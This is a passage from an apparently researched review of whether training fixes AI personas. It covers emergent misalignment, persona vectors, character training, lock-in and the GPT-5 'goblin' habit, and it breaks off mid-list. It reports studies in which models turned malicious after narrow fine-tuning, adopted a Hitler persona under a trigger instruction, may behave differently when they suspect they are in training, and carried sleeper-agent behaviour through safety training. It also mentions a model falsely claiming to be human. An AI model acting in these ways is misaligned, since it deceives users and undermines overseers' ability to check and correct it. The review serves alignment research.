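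Some evidence comes from training that generalises in odd ways. A model trained to use archaic names for birds also stated that the United States has 38 states, as a nineteenth-century author might. Assistants also sometimes describe themselves as human. For example, a Claude model running a vending business told a customer it was wearing a navy blazer.

Other evidence comes from sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into separate features that people can often interpret. An autoencoder trained on a pretrained model usually still works on the tuned version. One study that Marks and colleagues cite found that under 1% of features were specific to the tuned model. They warn that features inherited from pretraining may simply be easier to interpret, which would exaggerate the overlap.

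*How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?* (2026) reached a compatible result by measuring how 57 persona attributes change a model's answers before and after training. Training strengthened some effects and weakened others, but they generally kept the direction they had in the base model.

Marks and colleagues also discuss a strict version of the idea, in which fine-tuning works like updating a belief about which character is speaking. For two characters $A$ and $B$ and training examples $D = (x_1,y_1), \dots, (x_n,y_n)$, Bayes' rule gives

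$$\frac{P(A \mid D)}{P(B \mid D)} = \frac{P(A)}{P(B)} \prod_{i=1}^{n} \frac{P(y_i \mid x_i, A)}{P(y_i \mid x_i, B)}$$

Each example multiplies the odds of $A$ over $B$ by how many times more likely $A$ is to give that answer. Suppose the odds of a malicious assistant start at one in a million, and a malicious assistant is twice as likely as a well-meaning one to write sabotaged code. Twenty examples of sabotaged code make the two about equally likely, and forty make a malicious assistant nearly certain.

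Under this rule, the order of the examples doesn't matter, just as the order of rounds doesn't matter under a moving reference. An early round can therefore select a character quickly but cannot make it permanent. The exception is again a character that influences later training data, as in the continued DPO runs where traits grew.

Marks and colleagues think the strict version is probably too strong. In one test, they gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a message in which the user promised a pleasant task if a coin landed heads and a harmful one if it landed tails, and cut the message off just before the result. The model completed it with heads 88% of the time and tails 1% of the time, while its pretrained version typically gave even odds across variants of this test. Tuning had therefore also changed how the model writes text outside the Assistant's turns.

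These experiments leave open whether the persona accounts for all of a model's goal-directed behaviour. The possibilities range from a network that has its own goals and only plays the Assistant to one that is a neutral simulator. In between, tuning might add a simple mechanism that picks a persona to suit each user, for instance to keep them engaged. Such a model could look settled on average while showing different characters to different people, as the model studied by Williams and colleagues did.

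If pretraining supplies the characters, it can also shape the Assistant before preference tuning begins. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) tested this by varying how pretraining data portrays AI systems. The resulting differences in misalignment persisted through post-training and further fine-tuning on 1.86 million ordinary conversations. This is evidence that such differences can last, but not that they are locked in. The models also showed no sign of the elasticity that Ji and colleagues describe.

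### Measuring a persona inside a model

As a language model processes a token, each layer produces a long list of numbers, called activations. To find a direction in these numbers that corresponds to a trait, researchers collect activations while the model shows the trait and while it does not, average each set, and subtract:

$$v = \bar{h}_{\text{trait}} - \bar{h}_{\text{no trait}}$$

The resulting vector $v$ is called a persona vector. Projecting new activations onto $v$ gives a score for the trait, and adding a multiple of $v$ to the activations makes the model show more of it, which is known as steering. Marks and colleagues summarise work by Chen and colleagues (2025), who found such vectors for evil, sycophancy and a tendency to hallucinate. Training data, system prompts and examples within a prompt all moved models along the same vectors, so we can't tell from a high score whether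 the change will last beyond the conversation.

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) applied the method to whole characters. They had three open models, with 27 to 70 billion parameters, play 275 roles such as consultant, bard and ghost. Each model gave 1,200 answers per role, and the researchers averaged its activations over the answers that stayed in role. The roles differed most along a direction that ran from fantastical characters to evaluators and consultants, and the default persona lay close to the consultants' end. Lu and colleagues define the assistant axis as the average activation of the default persona minus the average over all the roles.

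Much of this structure seems to exist before tuning. When the researchers ran a tuned Gemma model's answers through its pretrained version, they found nearly the same main directions. When they steered two pretrained models towards the Assistant end of the axis, the models completed the phrase "My job is to" with supportive professions more often and religious purposes less often. These results support the idea that tuning selects from existing characters, though they do not show how firmly it does so.

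In simulated conversations, the tuned models stayed near the Assistant end of the axis while helping with code or writing, but drifted away when users discussed emotional problems or pressed them about their own nature. The latest user message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in where a reply fell on the axis. Lu and colleagues conclude that post-training "only loosely tethers" models to the Assistant persona.

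They reduced the drift by setting a minimum position on the axis:

$$h \leftarrow h - v \cdot \min(\langle h, v\rangle - \tau,\; 0)$$

Here $\langle h, v\rangle$ is the projection of the activations onto the axis and $\tau$ is the lowest value allowed. A projection above $\tau$ doesn't change, and if $v$ has length one, a lower projection rises to exactly $\tau$. Applying this limit across several layers cut harmful answers to persona-based jailbreaks by nearly 60% without reducing performance on four capability tests.

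This drift happens while the weights stay fixed, so each new conversation starts from the default persona again. The default persona could therefore still be hard to change through training, even if the model easily drifts from it within a conversation.

### Training a character deliberately

In *Open Character Training*, Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) published the first open implementation of character training. They trained three chat models of 4 to 8 billion parameters to adopt each of 11 personas, including sarcastic, loving and misaligned ones.

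The procedure starts with a constitution, a handwritten list of about ten first-person statements. One line for the humorous persona begins "I am not afraid to gently tease or use playful banter".

The next stage is DPO. A larger model, GLM 4.5 Air, receives the constitution and answers a set of prompts in character, while the model in training answers the same prompts without the constitution. GLM's answers become the preferred ones and the other model's the rejected ones, without anyone comparing them. As in the OLMo 3 data that Blank and colleagues studied, training on these pairs rewards anything that distinguishes the preferred answers from the rejected ones, so the model may also pick up habits of GLM that aren't in the constitution.

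In the final stage, the model generates its own training data. It answers each of ten prompts about itself 1,000 times, including one that asks for an encyclopaedia-style biography. It also holds 2,000 conversations in which it plays both sides in the same persona. Supervised fine-tuning on these 12,000 texts is meant to teach the model details of the character that the constitution leaves out.

To test whether the personas were more than role-play, the researchers took 500 prompts and added an instruction to drop any role-play, worded in eight ways. A classifier then predicted which of the 11 personas had produced each answer. Models given their persona only through a system prompt often went back to sounding like an ordinary assistant. Steering preserved the persona well in Llama and Gemma but poorly in Qwen. The character-trained models stayed in character best on average.

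In another test, the original model wrote the first answer and the trained model replied to the follow-up "Tell me more". After DPO alone, the classifier's F1 score (1 is perfect) ranged from 0.66 to 0.84 across the three models. After DPO and the reflections, it ranged from 0.86 to 0.95. Another language model judged the character-trained answers more coherent than the steered ones in 78% to 94% of comparisons.

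Maiya and colleagues did not try to train the finished personas away, so these results show only that the personas withstand prompts. But all three models already had a default character from their developers' tuning, and a fairly small amount of extra training replaced it so thoroughly that asking for the model's "real identity" often failed to bring the default back.

The three models also became more alike after training on the loving constitution. In the Elo rankings of traits that Lambert describes, the average correlation between models rose from 0.44 to 0.87. This resembles the two-copy test for lock-in, since models with different histories received similar later training and lost much of their initial difference. It is a mild version, because a loving character is not far from the helpful one that chat models usually start with.

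### Side effects and weaker personas in agent tasks

Training one trait can change others. *Side Effects of Character Training* compared 11 personas in Qwen 2.5 7B. Each persona was trained separately from the same chat model, so the study did not test what happens when a model is trained on one character after another. Language models judged which answer to a moral dilemma better matched each constitution. Training raised a model's Elo rating on its own constitution by an average of 156 points, which corresponds to an underlying score about 2.5 times the original model's.

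The sarcastic model gained 140 points on the misalignment constitution, more than the 115 gained by the model trained to be misaligned. Prompting the original model to be sarcastic did not have this effect. If this result is right, an early round of preference tuning that rewards wit could also make a model more hostile. However, some judges may have mistaken irony for malice. In one of the study's examples, the sarcastic model appears to be mocking a plan to hide its powers from city officials rather than endorsing it.

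Every persona except goodness also lowered the model's goodness rating. The study suggests that the chat model was already near its upper limit on that trait, so almost any change would lower the rating.

The researchers then prompted the loving, sarcastic and misaligned models to adopt each of the three characters. Of the variation that training and prompts explained, training accounted for 95% in loving scores but only 43% in misalignment scores. A loving prompt removed most of the misaligned model's bad behaviour. A persona that conflicts with a model's earlier tuning may therefore be easier to dislodge than one that agrees with it.

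*Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) found side effects in a more practical setting. Models trained to be cautious with money became cautious with other resources too, as intended, but they also came to favour more immediate rewards. The results depended strongly on the model family.

Trained personas also weaken outside the chat format. When models from Open Character Training write emails as agents, calling tools in a loop until they send the message, the same classifier identifies their personas much less reliably than in chat, though still better than chance. Most of the drop seems to come from the agent setting and a smaller part from the email format. A developer who tested character only in chat could overestimate how consistent it is, even if the model is never trained further.

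### Emergent misalignment and its reversal

In 2025, Betley and colleagues found that fine-tuning GPT-4o on insecure code made it malicious in conversations unrelated to programming. It praised Nazis and gave dangerous medical advice, although the training data contained neither. This effect, called emergent misalignment, is a clear case of narrow training changing a whole persona.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) then looked for the cause inside the model in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. They also produced emergent misalignment by training models on bad advice about health, law and car maintenance, and by using reinforcement learning that rewarded wrong answers. Under supervised fine-tuning, models that had already received safety training became about as misaligned as models that hadn't.

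Using a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features, the researchers searched for features that had become more active after the harmful training. The one that most strongly controlled the misalignment responded to quotations from morally dubious characters in pretraining text, and they call it the toxic persona feature. Steering towards it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and steering away from it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. The feature became more active when as little as 5% of the training data was bad, even though the models still scored 0% on the misalignment test, so a persona can begin to shift before its behaviour visibly changes.

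Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four open models. Steering a single feature produced misalignment rates of up to 62%, and steering in the opposite direction returned misaligned models almost to normal. Fine-tuning on human-written web documents about villains did not reliably cause misalignment, but fine-tuning on question-and-answer pairs based on the same documents did. Persona selection may explain this, since a story about a villain is little evidence about the Assistant's character, whereas in the pairs the Assistant behaves like a villain.

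Reversing the change took little training. Wang and colleagues started with a GPT-4o model misaligned by 6,000 examples of insecure code and fine-tuned it on secure code, using four examples per step. After 35 steps, misalignment had fallen to 0.1%, which came from a single ambiguous answer. They report this as 120 examples, although 35 steps of four make 140. Fine-tuning on correct health advice, unrelated to the original training, reduced misalignment to 0.5% in the same number of steps.

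The correction therefore used about 2% as many examples as the harmful training. Under the strict Bayesian version of persona selection, so few examples could cancel the 6,000 harmful ones only if each provided more than 40 times as much evidence. A more likely explanation is that the original assistant character was still largely intact and needed little training to return. In that case, the result shows that a recent, narrow change is easy to undo, but it is weaker evidence about a character built up over many rounds of tuning.

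On a wider set of tests, every kind of misbehaviour declined, but some had not returned to normal after 180 steps. The model corrected with health advice remained more likely to write insecure code than the one corrected with secure code. Wang and colleagues caution that light fine-tuning may not fix other kinds of misalignment.

Developers may also be able to stop training before the persona changes. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found that models master the narrow task before they become misaligned. In one example, a model trained on insecure code had learned the task by step 8 and was still aligned then, but it was misaligned by step 40.

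In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) show that a reversal can look more complete than it is. They trained GPT-4o on insecure code and then on up to 10,000 examples of helpful and harmless chat. After all 10,000 examples, the model gave almost no misaligned answers to the standard questions. When a system prompt asked for answers as a Python string, a format that resembled the harmful training data, 0.41% of answers were misaligned, compared with 0% for an unmodified model.

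That is roughly ten answers out of 2,400, so the correction removed nearly all of the problem. Some of it remained, though, even after more corrective examples than there had been harmful ones. This could be because general chat did little to correct behaviour in a coding context, rather than because of lock-in.

Mixing insecure code with chat data worked much less well than training on them in sequence. A GPT-4o model trained on 90% insecure code and 10% chat gave misaligned answers to the standard questions less than 0.4% of the time, but 25% of the time with the coding prompt.

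Training can also produce a persona that appears mainly when a particular instruction is present. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on data that normally leads it to identify as Hitler in answers with a particular format. During training, they told the model to adopt an unexpected character when role-playing, which was meant to explain the odd answers and keep them from changing its default character. When tested without that instruction, seven of the ten models trained with it claimed to be Hitler in at most 1% of answers, compared with 31% for models trained without it. When tested with the instruction, the nine models where the method had worked did so in close to 100% of answers. Some models may also act as trained only when the context suggests they are in training, which would make their character look more settled than it is.

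*Context Awareness* comes closer to training on successive characters. It took models trained on the 11 Open Character Training personas and fine-tuned them on data that causes emergent misalignment. In Qwen, every persona reduced the rate of severely misaligned answers, even those with no obvious connection to safety. Results in Llama were mostly similar, but the sarcastic persona made the misalignment far worse.

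This experiment also has the form of the two-copy test, and the models ended up different, which suggests that early character can change the effect of a later round. But if even irrelevant personas helped, part of the benefit may have come from the extra training. The experiment did not try to remove the personas, so it cannot show whether any were locked in.

Researchers can remove a persona with little data. *LLM Persona Unlearning* (2026) used 400 training pairs for each combination of model and persona. For an impolite persona in a Gemma model, its method reached a forgetting score of 100, where higher scores mean weaker expression of the persona. Response quality was 94.6, compared with 72.5 for an earlier method.

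### The Lock-In Phase Hypothesis

Some researchers expect personas to become harder to change as models improve. Amaral and Aschheim (2025), in *The Lock-In Phase Hypothesis*, compare this to how identity settles in human adolescence. They define a lock-in phase as a period of training or deployment in which a model's characteristics show "measurable persistence under standardized perturbations". Those perturbations include prompts, so a model could meet much of this definition even if no one had tried to change its characteristics through training.

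They propose four signs that a model's identity has consolidated:

- Its behaviour stays stable when users reword prompts, swap roles or try mild jailbreaks.
- It relies on internal features that change little after small fine-tuning updates.
- In a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to a few specialised subnetworks, the choice of subnetwork becomes more consistent.
- Reversing its core refusals or preferences requires large weight changes or reduces its capabilities.

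Only the resistance to reversal bears directly on whether later training can remove a trait. Their experiments mainly measured stability under prompts. They fine-tuned four chat models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, to act as a cautious scientist and calculated a score called refusal elasticity at successive checkpoints:

$$\mathrm{RE} = 1 - 2\,\mathbb{E}_{s}\big[\,|p_s - \bar{p}|\,\big]$$

Here $p_s$ is the probability that the model refuses under steering prompt $s$, and $\bar{p}$ is the average across prompts. Despite the name, a higher score means less elastic behaviour. A model scores 1 if it refuses equally often under every prompt, even if it never refuses. A model that refuses under one prompt in ten and complies under the rest scores 0.64, as does one that refuses under nine in ten. The score therefore measures consistency across prompts but doesn't distinguish a model that usually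 refuses from one that usually complies.

In the Gemma model, the score rose from about 47% to 64% within 20 steps, then fell back towards its starting level by step 75. In a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, it rose from about 17% to over 80%, while the activations barely moved along the persona direction. Disclaimers also became more common at the peak, so Amaral and Aschheim suggest that part of the increase may not reflect firmer refusals. The smallest Llama model's refusals peaked, collapsed and partly recovered. The largest Llama model had only five checkpoints.

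These results support the claim that behaviour can change quickly during fine-tuning. They are poor evidence that it then settles, because in Gemma the stability faded as the training that had produced it continued.

Amaral and Aschheim did not test whether further training could reverse the changes. They predict that after consolidation, reversing a preference will require more fine-tuning and cause a larger loss of accuracy on other tasks. As a precedent, they cite work on sleeper agents, models whose hidden misbehaviour persisted through safety training. The rapid recovery of misaligned GPT-4o models is evidence against this, although their misaligned persona was recent. Amaral and Aschheim propose testing the prediction by measuring the smallest KL divergence from the current model that reverses a refusal. Repeating the measurement after each preference round would show whether the character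 becomes harder to change.

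## How much variety each training stage removes in open models

Most of the experiments so far gave finished models a small amount of extra training with artificial data. The Allen Institute for AI publishes the weights of OLMo 3 after every stage of its tuning, so researchers can measure how a full-scale process changes a model's answers. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, compared 13 versions of the 7-billion-parameter model on 15 tasks, from arithmetic to short stories and contested questions. They measured how much variety the answers lost, not whether a trait or stance persisted. But one version was trained from another that had already lost variety, so the comparison also shows whether later training can restore it.

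### Measuring the variety of sixteen answers

Karouzos and colleagues sampled 16 answers to each prompt. An embedding model turned each answer into a vector, a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings have vectors pointing in similar directions. The cosine of the angle between two vectors is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Semantic diversity is one minus the average cosine over all pairs of answers:

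$$D = 1 - \frac{2}{K(K-1)}\sum_{i<j}\cos(e_i, e_j)$$

Here $K$ is the number of answers and $e_i$ is the vector for answer $i$.

*The Vendi Score* (2022) introduced a way to express variety as an effective number of different answers. The calculation arranges the cosines in a $K \times K$ matrix, divides it by $K$ and finds its eigenvalues $\lambda_i$, which add up to one. The score is the exponential of their entropy:

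$$\mathrm{VS} = \exp\Big(-\sum_i \lambda_i \log \lambda_i\Big)$$

Suppose a model answers the question about banning cars four times, giving two pairs of identical answers, with a cosine similarity of 0 between the pairs. The non-zero eigenvalues are 1/2 and 1/2, so the Vendi score is 2. The semantic diversity is 0.67. With three answers of one kind and one of the other, the eigenvalues are 3/4 and 1/4, the Vendi score is 1.75 and the semantic diversity is 0.5.

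Real answers to the same prompt are rarely that different. Sixteen answers score 3.9 if every pair has a cosine similarity of 0.7, and 1.8 if the similarity is 0.9, so a score of 1.8 doesn't mean that a model expresses about two opinions.

The score also gives little weight to rare answers. If 15 of the 16 answers are identical and the last is completely different, the score is only 1.26. *Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) proposes variants that are more sensitive to rare items. The order 0.1 variant gives the same sample a score of 1.86.

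### Losses along three lineages

The three lineages of OLMo 3 models start from the same base model. The Think models write out their reasoning before they answer, and their SFT data contains about 2.3 million examples from two teacher models. The Instruct models answer directly and learn from about 2.2 million examples from a wider range of sources. Both then go through DPO and a variant of GRPO that has no KL penalty and rewards checkable answers. The RL-Zero models skip SFT and DPO, so reinforcement learning starts from the base model.

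The table shows how semantic diversity changed at each stage, as a percentage of the base model's diversity, averaged over the 15 tasks.

| Lineage | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Left at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | – | – | −7 | 93% |

The average Vendi score fell from about 3.4 in the base model to about 1.8 in the final Think and Instruct models.

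In the Think lineage, nearly all the narrowing happened before any preference tuning. Karouzos and colleagues attribute this to the SFT data, which came from two related teachers that write similar answers. DPO then had little variety left to remove. Earlier research had pointed to preference tuning as the source of narrowing. Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues found in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (2023) that RLHF generalised better than SFT to unfamiliar inputs but produced less varied outputs.

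Responses narrowed in meaning but not in wording. On story prompts in the Think lineage, semantic diversity fell from 0.54 to 0.20, while a measure of distinct word sequences rose from 0.23 to 0.80. Roe and colleagues likewise found that a model's wording could become less predictable as it converged on a trait.

RL-Zero kept most of its variety partly because it changed less. Its models solved 50% to 61% of arithmetic word problems on the first attempt, compared with 56% for the base model and 93% for the final Think model. A judge model rated their stories about equal to the base model's. This fits the calculation that rewarding only correctness leaves other choices in their original proportions, but it is weak evidence because the models barely improved.

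### Wrong answers and real narrowing

A model that stops making mistakes gives less varied answers. To separate this effect from a real loss of variety, Karouzos and colleagues measured diversity on six tasks with checkable answers, both across all 16 answers and across only the correct ones.

On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, diversity fell from 0.411 in the base model to 0.093 in the final Instruct model across all programs, but only from 0.123 to 0.091 among correct ones. About nine-tenths of the loss therefore came from removing faulty code. The researchers estimate that real narrowing accounted for 57% to 64% of the loss on mathematics and 83% on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions about format.

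This method can't be applied to contested questions, which have no correct answers to separate out. On PRISM, a set of prompts from a study of how people's preferences differ, both final models lost 78% of the base model's diversity, and the Vendi score fell from 4.6 to 1.6. A judge model preferred their answers to the base model's in more than 90% of comparisons, so some of the lost variety was probably bad writing. We don't know how much of it was legitimate points of view. WildBench, the other set that Karouzos and colleagues class as value-laden, consists of difficult requests from real users, and many of those requests have little to do with values.

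Karouzos and colleagues also used a classifier to estimate whether sentences in one answer imply or contradict those in another. A score above 1 means contradictions outweigh implications. On PRISM, the base model scored 1.09, the final Think model 1.04 and the final Instruct model 0.95. They interpret the Instruct model's score as a loss of variety in stance as well as form.

The evidence for this is weak. The method pairs sentences by position, and PRISM answers averaged over 700 words, so two answers that make the same points in a different order may look unrelated. Karouzos and colleagues also acknowledge that the Think model's contradictions may reflect incoherence rather than a range of stances.

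### Variety regained by a narrowed model

In the Instruct lineage, the developers started Instruct-SFT from Think-SFT, not from the base model, so average diversity did not fall steadily. It dropped to 38% of the base level in Think-SFT, rose to 62% in Instruct-SFT, and fell again to 39% after DPO.

For the median task, Instruct-SFT regained 40% of what Think-SFT had lost, but seven tasks regained more than half and seven regained 16% or less. The table gives the semantic diversity for some of these tasks.

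| Task | Base | Think-SFT | Instruct-SFT | Share regained | Instruct after DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 0.353 | 0.119 | 0.327 | 89% | 0.158 |
| MATH-Algebra | 0.146 | 0.054 | 0.132 | 85% | 0.071 |
| CNN/DailyMail (news summaries) | 0.279 | 0.083 | 0.223 | 71% | 0.075 |
| GSM8K (arithmetic word problems) | 0.172 | 0.061 | 0.105 | 40% | 0.141 |
| Alpaca (general instructions) | 0.319 | 0.141 | 0.170 | 16% | 0.120 |
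| PRISM | 0.408 | 0.100 | 0.141 | 13% | 0.096 |
| WritingPrompts (stories) | 0.540 | 0.240 | 0.276 | 12% | 0.225 |
| WildBench | 0.335 | 0.160 | 0.129 | −18% | 0.122 |

Among correct answers to mathematics problems, Instruct-SFT regained 51% of the lost diversity on GSM8K, 87% on algebra and 92% on geometry, so the extra variety did not come just from new mistakes.

The recovery in summaries is harder to attribute to retraining. Karouzos and colleagues switched off the Think models' written reasoning and report that this restored no variety on any task. But in their own figures, Think-SFT's diversity on CNN/DailyMail summaries rose from 0.083 to 0.249 without reasoning, above Instruct-SFT's 0.223. The summaries may have become more varied because the Instruct model answers directly, not because of what it learned. Switching off the reasoning made little difference in mathematics or on TruthfulQA,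 so retraining is the better explanation there.

These results are evidence that narrowing can be reversed. The second SFT stage was about as large as the one that had caused the narrowing, and it wasn't designed to restore variety. But SFT supplies answers written elsewhere, whereas many preference rounds depend on what the policy still produces. *When RL Fails after SFT* (2026) describes excessive SFT as saturating a policy before reinforcement learning begins. In its experiments, the average entropy of the model's next-token choices was 0.184 after moderate SFT and 0.024 after excessive SFT.

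Recovery was weakest on the open-ended prompts, where a model's character matters most. The Instruct data may contain answers to such prompts that are similar to each other, or the Think stage may have caused a lasting loss of variety. Training the base model directly on the Instruct data would distinguish these explanations. If the resulting model also scored about 0.14 on PRISM, the Think stage would have had no lasting effect on variety there.

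*The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026) offers a hint about how much survives from the Think stage. It measured which questions a model gives way on when a user states an opposing opinion, and how closely this pattern matched that of the finished model. Across 29 lineages, the median match was 0.03 for the base model, where the released model scores 1 by definition. For the OLMo 3 models, the match between one lineage's checkpoints and the other lineage's final model never exceeded 0.23. Most of the pattern thus formed separately in each lineage, even though both passed through Think-SFT.

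### Similarity between different models

If models with different histories all give the same answers, their early differences can't have mattered much. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) reported in *Artificial Hivemind* that models are strikingly alike. They sampled 50 answers to each of 100 open-ended questions. In 79% of cases, the answers from a single model had an average cosine similarity above 0.8. Between different models, the average ranged from 0.71 to 0.82.

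Part of this similarity comes from answering the same question. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) found that 20% to 32% of answer pairs passed the 0.8 threshold even when they expressed different ideas. Pairs in the original study passed it two to three times as often, so some excess similarity remains. But neither study collected human answers, which would show how much similarity is normal.

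Schaeffer and colleagues also examined 750 metaphors about time from 15 models. Time was a river in 80.5% of the answers, but 36 other comparisons appeared, mostly in answers that offered several metaphors. A later preference round could reward one of these rarer comparisons because the models do produce them.

*Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (Qiu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared models on 25 measures of content and form, and followed five families of open models from 2024 to 2026. Answers from the same model became more alike on 17 of the 22 measures that changed significantly, while answers from different models became less alike on 14 of 21. The embedding distance between models fell by 10%, but a sentence-by-sentence comparison of content showed a 9.6% increase.

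The study also compared OLMo 3 with Tülu 3, an earlier open model, at matching stages of tuning. The content of their answers became more similar, with the average embedding distance between the models falling from 0.252 after SFT to 0.172 after DPO and 0.164 after reinforcement learning. Over the same stages, the models became more different in how they opened and closed their answers. Similar content is therefore poor evidence of a shared character.

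Neither kind of comparison amounts to the two-copy test for lock-in, and the models share much of their training data.

### Narrowing without lock-in, and lock-in without narrowing

Further SFT can still change a narrowed model. Think-SFT gave very similar answers on TruthfulQA, but one more stage of SFT restored most of the variety. In the survey experiments by Liu and colleagues, a second round of SFT reversed models that had almost always given one party's answer.

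A model can also be locked in without being narrow. Suppose a model supports car bans in half its answers and opposes them in the other half, with many different arguments on each side. If it still splits evenly after several rounds of ordinary-strength preference tuning that reward only support, its stance is locked in, even though its answers are as varied as before.

In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) draw a related distinction between a model's default stance and its ability to take another on request. They trained models towards one side of six cultural values, such as individualism over collectivism. Under SFT, the models soon chose the trained side on nearly all new questions. With more training, they also stopped following instructions to answer from the other side, and mostly could no longer identify which answer expressed that side.

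This second loss was easy to reverse. Dierking and colleagues took Llama models that almost never followed such instructions and briefly trained them to recognise which answer matched which value. The models then followed the instructions on over 90% of new questions, though similar wording in the recognition and instruction prompts may have helped. They also largely kept their default stance, but this is not evidence of lock-in either, because the extra training was not meant to change it.

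### What a test of stance variety would need

Embedding distances are a poor guide to stance. *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025) compared a headline about a polar bear study with a paraphrase and a negation of it. Most embedding models did not place the paraphrase much closer to the headline than they placed the negation. According to *Embedding Models for Stance-Aware Argument Retrieval* (2026), the main difficulty is separating arguments for and against the same claim, because they share so many words.

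Eight answers for car bans and eight against could therefore have an average cosine similarity of 0.9 if they all follow the same template, while sixteen answers in favour could average 0.7 if each gives a different reason. Semantic diversity would then be 0.1 for the model that takes both sides and 0.3 for the one that takes only one.

A better test would classify the stance of each answer directly, as *Value Drifts* did, and have people check a sample of the judge model's labels. It would also report results for each question separately, because a model that always supports car bans and always opposes rent control would look balanced if the test only totaled supporting and opposing answers across questions.

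Sixteen answers per question are too few to find rare stances. If a model takes a stance in 5% of its answers, a sample of 16 will miss it 44% of the time, compared with 8% for a sample of 50. The test should also include prompts that ask for each side, as Dierking and colleagues did, because a model may still express a stance on request that it never takes by default.

To test for lock-in, researchers would then have to train against the dominant stance and measure again. The public OLMo 3 checkpoints would suit this test well because researchers could train both the base model and Think-SFT towards the same rare stance, once with examples the model didn't write and once with judgements of each model's own answers.

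## Traits that carried over between versions of commercial models

Commercial developers rarely publish their intermediate checkpoints, so the evidence about their models comes from the developers' accounts and from outsiders who ask successive versions the same questions. OpenAI and Google DeepMind have both described traits that passed from one model to another. In both cases, much of the behaviour seems to have been passed on through answers written by other models.

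### The goblins in the GPT-5 series

After OpenAI released GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model had become oddly overfamiliar. OpenAI checked its answers for verbal tics, and a safety researcher who had seen "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked for those words to be included. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. The words mostly appeared in metaphors, and OpenAI did not find the increases alarming at the time.

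The habit of mentioning goblins became much more noticeable with GPT-5.4 in March 2026. The system prompt for Nerdy, one of the personalities ChatGPT users could choose, called for playful language and enthusiasm about science. Nerdy answers made up 2.5% of ChatGPT's output but contained 66.7% of its goblin mentions, about 78 times as many per answer as in the rest of ChatGPT.

The system prompt explains part of this difference, because a model told to be playful will use stranger metaphors. To see whether training also contributed, OpenAI had its coding agent, Codex, compare reinforcement learning answers with and without creature words on the same tasks. The reward signal meant to encourage the Nerdy personality scored the answers with creature words higher in 76.2% of the datasets.

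That reward applied only with the Nerdy prompt. But as creature words became more common under the prompt during training, they increased by nearly the same proportion without it. If the rate under the prompt had tripled from 2% to 6% of answers, a rate of 0.03% elsewhere would have risen to about 0.09%. OpenAI concludes that the habit probably spread from the Nerdy training to answers without the prompt. The effects of narrow fine-tuning spread in a similar way in the emergent misalignment experiments.

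### From one model's answers to the next model's training data

OpenAI describes a feedback loop with five steps:

1. The reward favours a playful style.
2. Some of the rewarded answers contain creature words.
3. The model uses those words more often in the answers it samples during training.
4. Some of these answers become SFT data.
5. Training on that data makes the model still more likely to use the words.

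OpenAI found evidence of the fourth step when it searched GPT-5.5's SFT data. Many examples mentioned goblins or gremlins, and further searches found raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. Frogs also appeared, but most of those mentions were appropriate. The company does not report training a copy of GPT-5.5 without these examples, so we can't tell how much they contributed.

A rough calculation shows how the reward and the reused answers could together make the habit grow. Suppose reinforcement learning triples the share of answers that mention creatures, and half of the next version's SFT data comes from the trained model while the other half mentions no creatures. The next version then starts at 1.5 times its predecessor's starting rate, and the habit grows with each version. Without the reward, each version would start at half the previous rate, and the habit would fade even if nobody filtered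 the data. This fits the laboratory loops, in which traits usually faded or stayed level under imitation but grew when preferences favoured them.

GPT-5.5 never offered the Nerdy personality, yet its answers used creature words more often than GPT-5.4's did. Imitating a representative sample of earlier answers would not raise the rate, so the SFT data may have included a disproportionate number of Nerdy answers, or GPT-5.5's reinforcement learning may still have used the old reward. OpenAI says only that the model's training began before the company had found the cause.

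### What reduced the habit

OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality in mid-March, and creature words became less common in GPT-5.4 Thinking, the version of the model that reasons before answering. If former Nerdy users then received answers like everyone else's, goblin mentions would have fallen by about two-thirds without any change to the model's weights.

OpenAI changed future training by removing the reward that favoured creatures and filtering out data containing creature words. This came too late for GPT-5.5, and employees noticed that it often mentioned goblins as soon as they tested it in Codex. The company therefore added an instruction to Codex's prompt forbidding talk of goblins, pigeons and other creatures "unless it is absolutely and unambiguously relevant to the user's query" (quoted in Willison, 2026). According to Gizmodo's *'The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us'*, the instruction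 appeared twice in the prompt.

An instruction can suppress a habit while leaving it in the weights, and OpenAI published a command that runs Codex without the goblin instruction. The company does not report how often its models mention goblins with and without the instruction, or after training on the filtered data, so its account does not show how well either measure worked.

The goblin references are an example of persistence, helped by rewards and data that favoured them. They are not evidence of lock-in, because OpenAI does not describe any round of training that rewarded answers without creatures and failed to remove the habit. They show that a trait can survive in a product line for months without anyone wanting it. This trait was unusually easy to detect because a program can count the word "goblin". Excessive deference could spread in the same way but be harder to detect, because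 it need not involve any particular words.

### Gemini after supervised fine-tuning

The goblin episode began in reinforcement learning, but most of Gemini's safety-relevant traits seem to be present before that stage. The language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind gave the pretrained versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash only SFT on Gemini's usual data mixture, then compared them with the production models, which had also been through the remaining stages.

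The tests covered several kinds of behaviour:

- In alignment dilemmas, a judge model recorded how often each model made the wrong decision and how often it seemed aware that it was being tested.
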